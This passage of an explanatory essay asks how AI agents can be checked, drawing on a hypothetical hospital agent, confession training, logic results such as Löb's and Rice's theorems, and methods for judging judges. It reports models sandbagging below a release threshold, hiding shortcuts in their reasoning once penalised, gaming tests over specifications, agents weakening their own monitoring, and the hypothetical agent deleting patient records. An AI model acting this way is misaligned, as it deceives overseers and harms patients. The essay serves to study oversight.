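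Confessions also improved on tests unlike those used in training. When a model had misbehaved, it became more likely to report which instruction it had broken and that the misbehaviour was the reason. Results got worse on one test, in which the model learned that its developers wouldn't release it if it scored above 50%. Most of the failures there were borderline cases, in which the model reported giving wrong answers but not that it had done so to stay below the limit.

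Confessions therefore work better for some of the hospital agent's possible faults than for others. The agent can report that it broke the manager's instruction if it knows that deleting records leaves patients untreated, but if it believes the patients have already been treated, it has nothing to confess as far as it knows. Barak and colleagues found that honest confessions were less likely when the failure came from real confusion than when it was intentional. A wrong goal falls in between, because the agent might report the deletions accurately but leave out why it made them.

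A confession also comes after the action, too late to save the records unless somebody can restore them. The argument that honesty is easier applies best to admissions of guilt, because a report that everything is fine can be as hard to verify as the work itself. If no judge can tell that a plan is harmful, a model that writes "fully complied" may earn the reward even if it knows the plan is harmful. The same weakness allowed Christiano's human simulator to get a perfect score.

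Honest reports may also depend on the model expecting someone to reward honesty. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tested copies of a model from OpenAI's o3 line, taken from two stages of its training. The researchers taught some copies that graders reward finishing the task while the company's leaders demand honesty, and taught others the reverse. They then gave each copy a task in which it would suffer for refusing to falsify reports to a regulator. Copies from the later stage changed their behaviour more than earlier ones to match what they believed the graders wanted. A model like this might confess throughout training and stop when it concludes that nobody is grading its confessions.

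Other methods train models more directly to report honestly. In self-report fine-tuning, a model learns from conversations in which it lies about a fact in half the cases, then truthfully says whether it lied. *Split Personality Training* (2026) notes that this training also led models to admit to hidden goals, which the examples didn't cover. But Chaurasia, Tan and Li report that the training makes models worse at answering factual questions similar to those in the training conversations. *Split Personality Training* tries to avoid such side effects by putting the honest reporting in a small set of extra parameters, which stay switched off while the model does its main work.

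### When the check becomes a training target

A developer with a good detector for cheating may want to penalise the model during training whenever the detector finds some. The model can avoid the penalty by not cheating or by cheating in a way the detector misses, and training strengthens whichever behaviour works.

In a small Google training run that wasn't part of any released model, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning, as Dragan and Popa (2026) explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). During training, the model's use of words associated with shortcuts fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning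 them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A checker that looked only for open mentions of cheating would therefore have gone from missing about one shortcut in nine to missing more than one in three. Anyone judging the training by the number of mentions would have thought the model was improving. In a similar run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, the number of mentions stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. Google cites this result as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

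*Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) models the problem mathematically, with an agent that can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat in secret or report that it can't do the task. When detected cheating is penalised, honest work wins out on tasks the agent can solve. On the others, secret cheating wins out unless the reward for an honest report is high enough. In the paper's example, that means at least 0.87 with one monitor and at least 0.70 with three independent ones. These thresholds depend on the chosen parameters, and the agent in the example knows which tasks it can solve. But the result is consistent with the incentive to guess, since a model that gets no credit for "I don't know" has little reason to say it.

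The effect of penalising a model for cheating also depends on how the cheating is detected. *HACKTRACE* (2026) compares two detectors in the training of a model that writes programs. One relies on the model's own report of whether it cheated, and the other learns from examples of what the model did. Late in training, 1.6% of the solutions that passed their tests involved cheating when the penalty used self-reports, against 0.1% with the other detector. In some longer runs, the model penalised on its self-reports stopped producing solutions at all, which avoided the penalty.

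The other detector didn't always have this advantage. When the researchers added problems whose tests contradicted the instructions, the self-report penalty kept cheating to 0.7%, as low as the better of two versions of the other detector. A self-report detector fitted to more complete data also avoided the decline in the longer runs. The experiment therefore shows only that penalising a self-report can go wrong.

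Confessions are meant to avoid the problem by rewarding the model for admitting that it cheated, without punishing the cheating. If OpenAI also used the confessions to reduce the task reward, the model would have a reason to hide its cheating again. Developers can therefore keep getting honest reports only if they don't use them in the most obvious way, which is to penalize the cheating they reveal.

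### What this means for building a checker

Clearer instructions can prevent some cheating without a checker. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes coding tasks in which a test contradicted the written specification. The instructions told the agent to follow the specification but also said that the work would count as accepted when all the tests passed. Two Claude models followed the specification. Five other models cheated to pass the tests in 88% of runs. One of them reasoned, "The tests are the source of truth since I can't modify them." When the researchers added a sentence establishing which instruction took priority, no model cheated in 280 runs, and in 279 the agent left the test failing and reported the conflict. The hospital manager could likewise tell the agent that treating patients matters more than the number on the display and ask it to report back if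 it can't shorten the list.

For the errors that remain, the evidence favours a checker that is separate from the agent. At a minimum, the software should present each plan in a new conversation. A model from another family is usually better still, and Lu and colleagues advise against using a strong reasoning model to check itself. Even so, a weak model from another family may raise so many false alarms that it isn't worth using. The hospital could choose between candidates by having its staff judge a few hundred of the agent's own plans and comparing each checker's verifier gain. Plans written by another model would be easier to collect, but they could hide the bias that Khullar and colleagues found.

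The checker should also be trained differently. Chen and colleagues' results suggest rewarding it for telling good plans from bad ones, and including enough bad plans that approving everything brings little reward. It should not be rewarded when the agent finishes a task, since that would give it an incentive to approve plans.

The hospital should not reward the agent just for getting a plan past the checker. If it kept training the agent on which plans had passed, the agent could learn to write plans that the checker approves, including bad ones. It would be safer to reward the agent for results that staff have confirmed, such as patients treated, and to give it some credit for reporting that it can't meet a target. The hospital could also keep one detector out of training and use it only to measure how often the agent misbehaves. Training would then not directly teach the agent to evade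 that detector, although an agent that had learned to conceal its behavior in general could still evade it.

Finally, the agent must not be able to change the check. ABC News reported in October 2026 that some of OpenAI's agents had weakened the company's monitoring of them. In the hospital, the checker's instructions and logs would need to be kept in a system that the agent has no permission to edit, even if the manager gives the agent a broad instruction such as clearing out whatever slows the records system down.

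## What a reasoning system can prove about itself

All the self-checks researchers have measured let some errors through. A proof would be more reassuring than a test because it can cover cases nobody has tried. If the hospital agent could prove that everything it will ever prove is true, its managers might let it act on its conclusions without any other checker. Logicians found in the 20th century that such a proof is either impossible or worthless.

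### A system that vouches for itself

A formal system consists of axioms, which are statements accepted without proof, and rules for deriving further statements. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. Since a proof is a string of symbols, it can be encoded as a number, much as a computer stores a document. Saying that a statement has a proof is then equivalent to saying that a number with certain properties exists. A system that can do enough arithmetic can therefore prove things about its own proofs.

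A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite, and sound if everything it proves is true. A sound system is consistent, because a statement and its opposite can't both be true. So a system that could prove its own soundness could also prove its own consistency.

Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system that can carry out a certain amount of elementary arithmetic can prove its own consistency. This is his second incompleteness theorem, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*. The arithmetic condition matters, because the logician Dan Willard built systems that prove their own consistency but are too weak to prove that every two numbers have a product. The theorem also concerns only proofs within the system itself. A different system may be able to prove the first one consistent, but then someone has to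 decide whether to trust the second system. This is why the guarantee for two of the programs that checked the Riemann proof assumes that set theory is consistent.

Even without Gödel's theorem, a system's proof of its own consistency would be poor evidence, because an inconsistent system can prove anything. Suppose the hospital agent's system proves both that a certain patient is waiting and that she isn't. From "she is waiting" it can derive "she is waiting or this system is consistent", since an "or" statement is true if either part is. Because it has also proved that she isn't waiting, it can conclude that the system is consistent. The same ordinary rules would let it prove any other statement, including that deleting every record is safe.

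Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that a reasoning system with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. Anyone who received such a proof would therefore know that something was wrong with the system.

### Löb's theorem

The agent might settle for less than a general proof of consistency and try to prove, for each statement P, "if this system can prove P, then P is true". Martin Löb showed in 1955 that this helps little. *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) gives his result in the form that if a system proves "if P is provable, then P", it also proves P. The system can therefore give this assurance only about statements that it can prove anyway.

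The result is surprising, but it follows from Gödel's theorem in a few steps:

- Suppose a system S proves "if S can prove P, then P".
- Make a larger system, T, by adding the axiom that P is false. T can then prove that S can't prove P.
- If T were inconsistent, S could prove P by assuming that P is false and deriving a contradiction. T can follow this reasoning too. Since T has proved that S can't prove P, it concludes that T is consistent.
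- By Gödel's theorem, a system that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. So T is inconsistent, which means that S can prove P.

### An agent that can't approve its own successor

An AI that rewrites its own code has a reason to require proof that each change preserves its goals, because even a tiny risk of corrupting them adds up over millions of changes. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, so the design repeats like tiles on a floor. Löb's theorem is an obstacle for the most straightforward design, an agent that acts only on proofs.

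Suppose the hospital agent carries out a plan only if it can prove that no waiting patient will lose their place. It considers building a faster successor with the same goal and the same proof system. It can't go through the successor's plans in advance, because a successor whose every decision it could predict would hardly be worth building. So it has to reason in general terms:

- The successor will carry out a plan only if it has proved the plan safe.
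- Any plan that this proof system can prove safe is safe.
- Therefore every plan that the successor carries out will be safe.

The agent can confirm the first line by reading the successor's code. The second line is that any plan that is provably safe is safe. By Löb's theorem, a system that proved this for every plan would also prove that every plan is safe, including the plan to delete all the records. A sound system can't prove it, so the agent has to reject a successor that reasons exactly as the agent does. The agent has the same difficulty trusting its future self, because tomorrow it will act on proofs it hasn't yet found.

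Requiring a safety proof for each change doesn't remove the problem, because the rule blocks even a change that leaves the agent's way of reasoning untouched. A critic of work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Yudkowsky works, suggested this rule. The critic accepted that it would forbid some changes that are safe but not provably safe, and didn't find that very restrictive. The reply, in *Here's a concrete way you could try to get stable self-modification*, was that MIRI's work had started from this "obvious" strategy, and that MIRI's objection was not the loss of those changes.

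### Trusting less

An agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker proof system. Suppose level 0 is some basic system, and each higher level has the axioms of the level below plus the assumption that whatever the level below proves is true. An agent at level 5 can approve a successor at level 4, which can approve one at level 3. After five replacements, the agent is at level 0 and can't approve a successor. Its designers therefore have to choose the number of generations in advance, and each generation can prove less than the one before.

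An agent can also trust any particular proof it has examined. If the successor sends it a proof that a plan is safe, the agent can check each line, and it then has its own proof that the plan is safe. Löb's theorem causes trouble only with proofs the agent hasn't seen. But relying on this method means the old agent has to keep checking proofs for as long as the successor runs.

For any given length, a consistent system can also prove that none of its own proofs up to that length ends in a contradiction, because there are only finitely many to check. Checking them one by one soon becomes impractical, since there are more strings of 1,000 symbols than atoms in the observable universe.

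Limiting the agent to short proofs doesn't by itself avoid Löb's theorem, which has a bounded version. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses this version to analyse programs that read each other's code. Each program searches for a proof, up to a certain length, that the other will cooperate, and cooperates only if it finds one. When such a program meets its own copy, each one's decision depends on the other's, so it isn't obvious that either search will succeed. The bounded theorem shows that both searches succeed and both programs cooperate if the length limit is high enough. The proof causes the cooperation it predicts, whereas a proof that deleting the records is safe would do nothing to make it safe.

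### Self-trust with probabilities

Löb's theorem is about proof, so a system that is less than certain of its beliefs may be able to avoid it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes for longer. The paper treats each probability as the price of a share that pays a dollar if the statement is true. Roughly, a system is a "logical inductor" if no trading strategy that a computer can work out quickly could make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount.

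A logical inductor's probabilities come to satisfy a form of self-trust. In rough terms,

P_now(claim, given that P_later(claim) > p) ≳ p.

For example, suppose the system currently assigns a claim a low probability. If it assumes that it will later assign the claim a probability above 95%, its estimate under that assumption is at least 95%. It treats its later estimate as better informed, but not as certain to be right.

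This could lead to a paradox. Consider the claim "tomorrow at ten you will give this claim a probability below 80%". Being confident at that time that the claim is true, or that it is false, would make the inductor wrong. As the inductor works through a series of such claims, its probabilities settle so close to 80% that no efficient strategy can profit by guessing which side of 80% they will fall on. The self-trust result allows for these cases by slightly blurring the information the inductor gets about its later probabilities.

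If its axioms are consistent, the inductor also becomes nearly certain that they won't produce a contradiction in proofs up to any length that a program can calculate. But its probability that they are consistent in general never reaches 1.

These guarantees hold only in the long run. A logical inductor would still meet the definition if someone set all its probabilities to zero on its 23rd day. The hospital wants to know whether the agent's reasoning about next Tuesday's deletions is reliable, and the guarantees can't establish this because they permit any finite number of bad days. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as theoretically interesting but impractical. It also forms beliefs without choosing actions, so it isn't yet an agent.

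*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) considers the question for agents that choose actions. These agents pick whichever action they expect to have the best results, judged by their own goals and probabilities, so they don't need a proof before acting. Under certain assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

The main difficulty with this result is its assumptions. In one version, the agent settles all its future responses in a single calculation, so it has no later decisions to trust. Another version assumes more or less directly that the agent considers its own decisions good, an assumption Demski and colleagues call "bold and unjustifiable". In their most realistic version, the agent knows its future decision rule but not what it will decide. It must still estimate the value of a future choice as accurately as if it knew the choice, which they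 compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. Each self-modification is also limited to changing one response.

A stable goal can still be unsafe. A hospital agent whose goal is to have fewer rows in a table could meet all these conditions, and would then have no reason to change its goal. Demski and colleagues want to use the same mathematics to study whether people have good reason to trust an AI, but they write that this work is still far from offering much practical advice.

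### Why no checker can judge every program

Rice's theorem rules out a general program that developers could use, in place of the agent's own judgment, to determine whether any proposed update is safe. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) gives the standard form of the theorem as "no non-trivial semantic property of programs is decidable". A semantic property depends on what a program does when it runs, not on how its code is written. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. "Decidable" means that a single procedure finishes with the right answer for every program.

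Suppose a checker could always correctly tell whether an update will ever delete the record of an untreated patient. A programmer could write an update that runs the checker on the update's own code, then deletes such a record if the checker approves and does nothing if the checker rejects it. The checker would be wrong in either case, so no such checker can exist.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) uses this construction to show that no automatic gate accepts exactly the updates that improve an AI agent. This holds even if the gate can make random choices and only has to be right two thirds of the time on each update. Hiding the gate's code makes it harder to write an update that the gate misjudges, but such an update still exists.

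Kang and Kim (2026) point out in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* that these limits do not rule out proving that a particular program is safe. A checker can require a proof with each program and reject any program whose proof is missing or faulty. If the proof system is sound, this checker never approves an unsafe program. It would reject the self-referring update. Once rejected, the update would do nothing, so the rejection would be a false alarm. Moser and colleagues show that any checker of this kind must reject infinitely many real improvements. Such a checker avoids the limit set by Rice's theorem by allowing a false alarm rate above zero.

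The Linux operating system provides a working example. Users can load small programs into its core, the kernel, which first analyses them for safety and sometimes rejects safe ones. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes a safe program, rejected by this analysis, that writes two pieces of data into an 800-byte space. The second piece can be no larger than the space the first leaves free, so they always fit. But the analysis tracks the two sizes separately, and since each could be as large as 800 bytes, it allows for a total of 1,600. In the newer arrangement, a program outside the kernel supplies a proof that the data fit, in this case one of 33 steps, and a checker inside the kernel verifies it.

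The checker then has to be correct. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in an earlier one, which accepted some kinds of step without checking that the conclusion followed. They showed that forged proofs could get unsafe programs into the kernel. Their replacement, Keel, rejected the forgeries and runs 1.3 times as fast as the old checker. It comes with a proof in Lean that it accepts only valid arguments. Gödel's theorem doesn't rule out such a proof, because Lean's logic is much stronger than the 50 rules that the kernel's checker applies. This is a practical use of the hierarchy of levels, in which a stronger system is used to prove things about a weaker one. People still have to trust Lean, the program that translates Keel's code for the compiler, and the part of the kernel that works out what the proof must show.

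### Systems that don't act on proofs

Today's AI agents don't need a proof before they act. A language model can suggest a new version of its own code without showing that everything the new version concludes will be true. According to Moser and colleagues, test suites, automated reviewers or models trained to score results typically determine whether such a change is adopted. Proof checking during an agent's work is still a research proposal. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) has a checked theorem for one form of this proof checking, but leaves building it across a network of machines as the next step.

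Löb's theorem therefore doesn't stop a present AI from helping to build its successor. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that these theorems limit self-improvement without ruling it out. It proposes that a system trust its successor approximately, over a limited period, instead of trying to prove itself sound. The objection is a good reply to anyone who cites Gödel or Löb to argue that AI systems can't check themselves, since people can't prove their own soundness either and still find mistakes in their work.

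Rice's theorem applies more widely, because it covers any automatic checker that must give a verdict on every program, even if the checker is a neural network. Kang and Kim prove a related result about testing. Suppose an AI suggests ways to attack a program, software tries each one, and the software declares the program safe after some number of failed attacks. However good the AI's suggestions are, this procedure will pass infinitely many unsafe programs. The result concerns all possible programs, though, and doesn't give a miss rate for the ones a hospital would install.

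Developers can avoid the problem of self-referring updates by checking a narrower property, such as whether an update does well on certain tasks within a time limit. The checker runs each update for the full time allowed, so checking takes longer than the limit. An update that ran the checker inside itself would therefore run out of time.

But a check that answers only the narrower question can miss a loss of ability. Moser and colleagues describe an agent that can initially solve 100 tasks but scores 0 because it finishes none within the time limit. Each update makes one task fast and causes the agent to fail another. After 50 updates, the agent scores 50 but can solve only 50 tasks. Every update passes the gate without any self-reference or attempt to deceive. Occasionally repeating the test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss, if that limit is long enough.

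The point about inconsistent systems has an informal counterpart. An agent's statement that its reasoning is reliable is evidence only if an agent with unreliable reasoning would be less likely to say the same. The hospital faces the bootstrapping problem again when it tries to find out whether this condition holds.

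## Judging soundness without a trusted standard to start from

Suppose the hospital has a separate model check each of the agent's plans. The manager wants to know whether to rely on its verdicts, and a short argument suggests that she can never find out:

- The checker's verdicts count only if she has reason to think the checker is reliable.
- That reason has to come from another check, such as a doctor's review of 200 verdicts.
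- The doctor's review counts only if she has reason to think the doctor is reliable.

Anyone who tests each checker with another checker needs an endless series of checks, a circle of checks that vouch for each other, or a starting point that nobody has checked. Sceptics in ancient Greece used similar arguments against all claims to knowledge. Proving a formal system consistent likewise takes assumptions that the system can't prove itself. The argument shows that nobody can establish that a checker is good without taking something for granted, but it doesn't show that the checker is bad.

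Philosophers called reliabilists reject the opening premise. They hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if no one has shown that the process is reliable. If they are right, a manager with a reliable checker is justified in believing its verdicts from the first day.

### The fuel gauge

In 2000 the philosopher Jonathan Vogel attacked this view with a story about a driver called Roxanne. Titelbaum sets it out step by step in *Tell Me You Love Me*. Roxanne's fuel gauge works, but she has never tested it. One morning she sees that it reads "full", and on that basis she believes that the tank is full. She deduces that the reading matched the tank. After doing this every day for weeks, she concludes from the gauge's perfect record that it is reliable.

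A reliabilist seems forced to accept her conclusion that the gauge is reliable. Her eyes and the gauge are both reliable, so on this view each of her daily beliefs is justified, and she has drawn only ordinary inferences from them. Yet she has learned nothing about the gauge, because a broken one would have given her the same perfect record. The problem would arise even if she hadn't generalised from many days. If she had known beforehand that the gauge was either always right or always wrong, the same reasoning would have let her conclude from a single reading that it was always right.

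Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem affects any theory that lets a source justify beliefs before anyone has reason to think the source is reliable. James Van Cleve replied in 2003 that a theory that rules out Roxanne's reasoning will lead to scepticism. Philosophers therefore need to know exactly what is wrong with her reasoning, and whether avoiding it is worth the scepticism that Van Cleve says would follow.

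Titelbaum's diagnosis is that Roxanne's test could not have counted against the gauge. He calls such a test a "no-lose investigation". The investigator starts with no justification for a claim, but she knows that nothing she is about to do will count against it and that she will end up justified in believing it if it is true. In his example, a king who wants to know whether a visiting jester is a ladies' man orders him to tell stories of his conquests, true ones if he has any and convincing inventions if not. The stories the king hears all happen to be true, but it would be absurd for him to think he had learned the answer.

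The hospital would repeat the king's mistake if it asked the checker, after each verdict, whether the verdict was right. A standard formula shows how little this would achieve:

odds that it is reliable, after the test = odds before × P(result | reliable) / P(result | unreliable).

If a good checker and a bad one would both answer "yes" every time, the fraction is 1, and even a thousand answers don't change the odds. Suppose Roxanne measures the tank with a dipstick instead. If a working gauge matches the dipstick 98% of the time and a broken one 20% of the time, each match multiplies the odds by 4.9, and ten independent matches multiply them by about eight million. The dipstick can have faults of its own, as long as its readings don't come from the gauge.

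Titelbaum describes several kinds of theory that avoid no-lose investigations. One is Crispin Wright's view that people are entitled to trust a few basic sources, such as perception, without evidence. This view again relies on an unchecked starting point, and it is hard to extend to a newly installed checker that the hospital could easily do without. Another kind holds that people who lack justification for a belief are always in a position to realise it. Roxanne's reasoning would then be a test that her belief could fail, because she would be able to tell whenever it was unjustified.

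### Damage that nobody feels

Some brain injuries suggest that a mind can lose this warning without noticing. People with Capgras delusion believe that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, often a spouse. According to the two-factor theory developed by the cognitive scientist Max Coltheart and his colleagues, the idea arises because the patient recognises the face but no longer has the usual emotional response to it. Other patients lack this response and never form the delusion, so the theory adds a second fault, in the process that normally evaluates beliefs and rejects implausible ones.

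Some patients agree that they would find their own story hard to believe if anyone else told it, but they continue to believe it. They don't notice the damage because it affects the process that would have detected it. Asking such a patient whether their reasoning is sound is another uninformative test, because they would say yes either way. The comparison with AI is only an analogy, but it is a reason not to rely on a system's own sense that its check is working.

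Information from outside can help a mind that still responds to it. *Epistemic Self-Doubt*, Sherrilyn Roush's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discusses a doctor who has just diagnosed a blocked blood vessel when someone points out that she hasn't slept for 36 hours. She ought to become less confident, but it is hard to explain why. Suppose she is more than 99% sure of the diagnosis and knows it. To be consistent, she must put the chance that she is confidently wrong below 1%. She therefore contradicts herself if she also accepts that exhausted doctors are often confidently wrong, but if she doesn't accept it, she has no reason to become less confident.

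Roush's solution is for the doctor to treat her own confidence like the reading on a thermometer. How often such readings are right is a fact about the world, separate from how sure she feels, and she can be uncertain about it. The rule is

P(diagnosis, given that my confidence is x and that diagnoses I hold with confidence x are right with probability y) = y.

If a doctor is 99% confident in her diagnoses after a sleepless night but only 70% of them are right, she should be 70% confident instead. A hospital could correct its checker's stated confidence in the same way. Roush notes that nobody could gather enough evidence in a lifetime to be certain how often one person is right at a given level of confidence. If somebody knows the right answers, this is easier to measure for a model, because it can judge thousands of cases in a day.

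In a medical version of the Roxanne case, a doctor with evidence that he is unreliable builds up an excellent record by counting every diagnosis he felt sure of as a success. One version of the calibration rule blocks this, because his known unreliability lowers his confidence in every diagnosis before he can count it. Roush doubts that the rule also stops someone who starts with no evidence about their own reliability, as a newly installed checker does.

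Calibration also doesn't show who reasoned well. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, Anton and Ana draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence, and only Anton has interpreted it correctly. Both then learn that people in their condition are right 60% of the time. Under a simple calibration rule, each should be 60% confident in their own conclusion.

### Examining the mind with the mind

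Yudkowsky took up the regress in 2008 in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences. He accepts that people can't examine their reasoning without reasoning. Someone who wonders whether to trust her brain has to use it to decide, and if she defers to a computer program, she still has to decide to trust the program.

He objects to ending the examination there. He distinguishes an assumption that people accept and never look at again from one that they keep testing with everything they know, even though some of what they know depends on it. He asks, for instance, how well his brain works in practice, on which kinds of problem, and whether natural selection could plausibly have produced a brain that gets things right. Unlike Roxanne's routine, these questions could have discouraging answers.

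His example of a bad circle is a sheet of paper with two sentences on it. One says that everything on the sheet is true, and the other says that a helium atom weighs 20 grams. Nothing about how the sentences got there would make them true, so a reader can't learn about helium by believing the sheet.

In the essay, Yudkowsky concedes to the sceptic that his own justifications eventually go round in a loop, and he relies on common sense to tell a good loop from a bad one. He also concedes that evidence can't choose a starting point by itself. Suppose someone draws nine balls from an urn, three red and six white. If every proportion of red was equally likely at the start and stays fixed from draw to draw, the chance that the next ball is red is 4/11. If the urn began with ten balls of each colour, seven of the remaining eleven are red, so the chance is 7/11.

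A mind could start by assuming that whatever has worked before is less likely to work again. It would then treat a method's constant failure as a reason to keep using it. Yudkowsky has no argument that would persuade such a mind otherwise.

Yudkowsky's advice therefore suits minds that are roughly sane to begin with. He thinks people can assume they have such minds partly because natural selection would have removed brains that reasoned backwards about everything. Training does something similar for an AI model, but it selects for high scores, so there is much more reason to trust the model's judgement where the scoring detected mistakes than where it missed them. A person whose ability to evaluate beliefs was damaged would, in following his advice, use that damaged ability to inspect itself. Comparing several judges can reveal faults that none of them can detect in itself.

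### Three plates

Engineers once faced a physical version of this problem. They tested whether a metal plate was flat by laying it against a flat plate, but they had to make the first flat plate with nothing to compare it to. In 1840 Joseph Whitworth described a method that uses three rough plates. The worker puts a thin layer of colour on one plate, rubs another against it to see where they touch, and scrapes down the high spots until the two touch all over.

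Two plates aren't enough, because one can bulge while the other has a matching hollow. The worker therefore continues until every pair among the three plates fits. Let a, b and c be the heights of the bulges in the middle of the plates, with a negative number for a hollow. Two plates fit only if their numbers add up to zero, so

a + b = 0, a + c = 0 and b + c = 0.

The first two equations make b and c equal. The last then makes both zero, so a is zero as well. The three plates are now flat, though none of them served as the standard.

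Comparing the plates in pairs can miss an error that all three share. If they all have the same slight twist, they still fit one another in every pairing. The worker can reveal the twist by giving one plate a quarter turn before comparing it with the others.

### Three judges

The same idea works for judges who say whether plans are good or bad. Suppose judges 1 and 2 are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂, each equally accurate on good plans and bad ones, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Let c₁₂ be the share of plans on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. A little algebra gives

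c₁₂ = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1).

The quantity 2p − 1 measures how far a judge is from guessing. It is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a judge who is always right. With a third judge there are three such equations. Multiplying c₁₂ by c₁₃ and dividing by c₂₃ cancels everything about judges 2 and 3:

(2p₁ − 1)² = c₁₂c₁₃ / c₂₃.

We can calculate the right-hand side by comparing the judges' verdicts, without knowing which plans were good. Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of plans, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. Then c₁₂ is 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48, c₁₃ is 0.32 and c₂₃ is 0.24. The formula gives 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, whose square root is 0.8, so judge 1 is right 90% of the time. Judge 2 is right 80% of the time and judge 3 is right 70% of the time.

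But −0.8 is also a square root of 0.64. Judges who are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time would agree with each other exactly as often as judges who are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, because reversing every verdict leaves the agreements unchanged. So the hospital has to assume that most of its judges do better than chance. This assumption is unproved but small, and a few plans with undisputed answers would support it. A judge who is right 90% of the time has a 73% chance of judging three such plans correctly, compared with one in a thousand for a judge who is right 10% of the time.

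The method needs many verdicts. With 100 plans, chance could easily move the 62% agreement rate by five points. Depending on the direction, that would shift the estimate for judge 1 from 90% to about 84% or to more than 100%. With 10,000 plans, an equally likely fluctuation would move the estimate by less than one point.

The formula can also be wrong when bad plans are rare. Three judges who approve everything always agree, so the formula scores them at 100%, although they miss every bad plan. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a more general method that estimates different kinds of error separately. Three judges can produce eight patterns of votes, and the frequencies of those patterns give seven independent numbers. In principle these are just enough to estimate a miss rate and a false alarm rate for each judge, plus the share of plans that are bad. The method still can't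 estimate these rates for judges who approve everything, because their votes produce only one pattern.

### When judges share their errors

The estimates can be badly wrong if the checkers' errors aren't independent. Suppose the hospital compares three checkers. Two turn out to be copies of one model that is right 70% of the time, and the third is an independent checker that is right 90% of the time. The copies always agree with each other, and each agrees with the independent checker on 66% of plans.

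| | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Copy A | 70% | 100% |
| Copy B | 70% | 100% |
| Independent checker | 90% | 66% |

The formula counts the copies' agreement as proof that both are right, so it ranks the best checker as the worst, and a hospital that acted on these figures would discard that checker.

Judges with nothing in common can also err together if some plans are hard for everyone. Suppose three judges are always right about half the plans and right 60% of the time about the rest. Any two of them agree on 76% of plans, from which the formula gives an accuracy of 86%, but each is right only 80% of the time overall.

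A fourth judge can reveal that the judges' errors aren't all independent. If they were, c₁₂ × c₃₄ would equal c₁₃ × c₂₄. If judges 1 and 2 are the copies, judge 3 is the independent checker, and judge 4 is another independent checker that is right 80% of the time, the two products are 0.48 and about 0.08, so the independence assumption fails. But the agreement figures don't identify which judges share errors. The copies might share theirs, or the copies might both be perfect while judges 3 and 4 share theirs.

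Language models share errors, and judges favour models that share theirs. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge other models' answers to 8,707 difficult questions without an answer key. The more a model's pattern of answers resembled the judge's, the higher the judge scored it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation arises because accurate models resemble accurate judges, but it was still between 0.35 and 0.65 when the researchers held accuracy constant.

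In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a large Llama model's answers as correct. On a multiple-choice version with known answers, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. As in Lu and colleagues' experiments, the leniency extended to similar models from other families.

Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. They tested models that are now old, so the size of the effect may have changed. If the trend has continued, agreement among the best available checkers is the hardest to interpret.

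To measure similarity, they started from an established formula that compares how often two models are right or wrong together with how often independent models would be:

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two independent judges score 0 on average. The two copies would agree on 58% of plans if their errors were independent, but they agree on all of them, so they score 1. Goel and colleagues' version also accounts for which wrong answer each model chose and how confident it was. Both versions depend on the models' accuracy, so calculating either score requires an answer key. The hospital could measure its checkers' shared errors on exam questions, but it would have to assume that the same pattern holds for plans.

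A subtler failure occurs when all the checkers measure the same wrong thing. Suppose three unrelated checkers each decide whether a patient is waiting by looking for an open record, and make independent slips when reading the database. Every comparison then fits the formula, which correctly gives their accuracy at detecting open records but not at detecting waiting patients. Phoning the patient can reveal the difference, but agreement among the checkers can't, just as comparing the plates in the usual position can't reveal a twist they all share.

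### Finding errors without knowing the answer

Consistency tests look for contradictions between answers instead of estimating accuracy. Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed them in 2023 for AI systems that outperform people, because people can't mark those systems' answers. Their tests found contradictions in three fields. A chess program gave opposing evaluations of positions that were equivalent under the rules. GPT-4 made forecasts in which a sporting record got worse over time, although a record can only stay the same or improve. An AI judge that had refused a defendant bail granted it after the researchers added a serious crime to the defendant's history.

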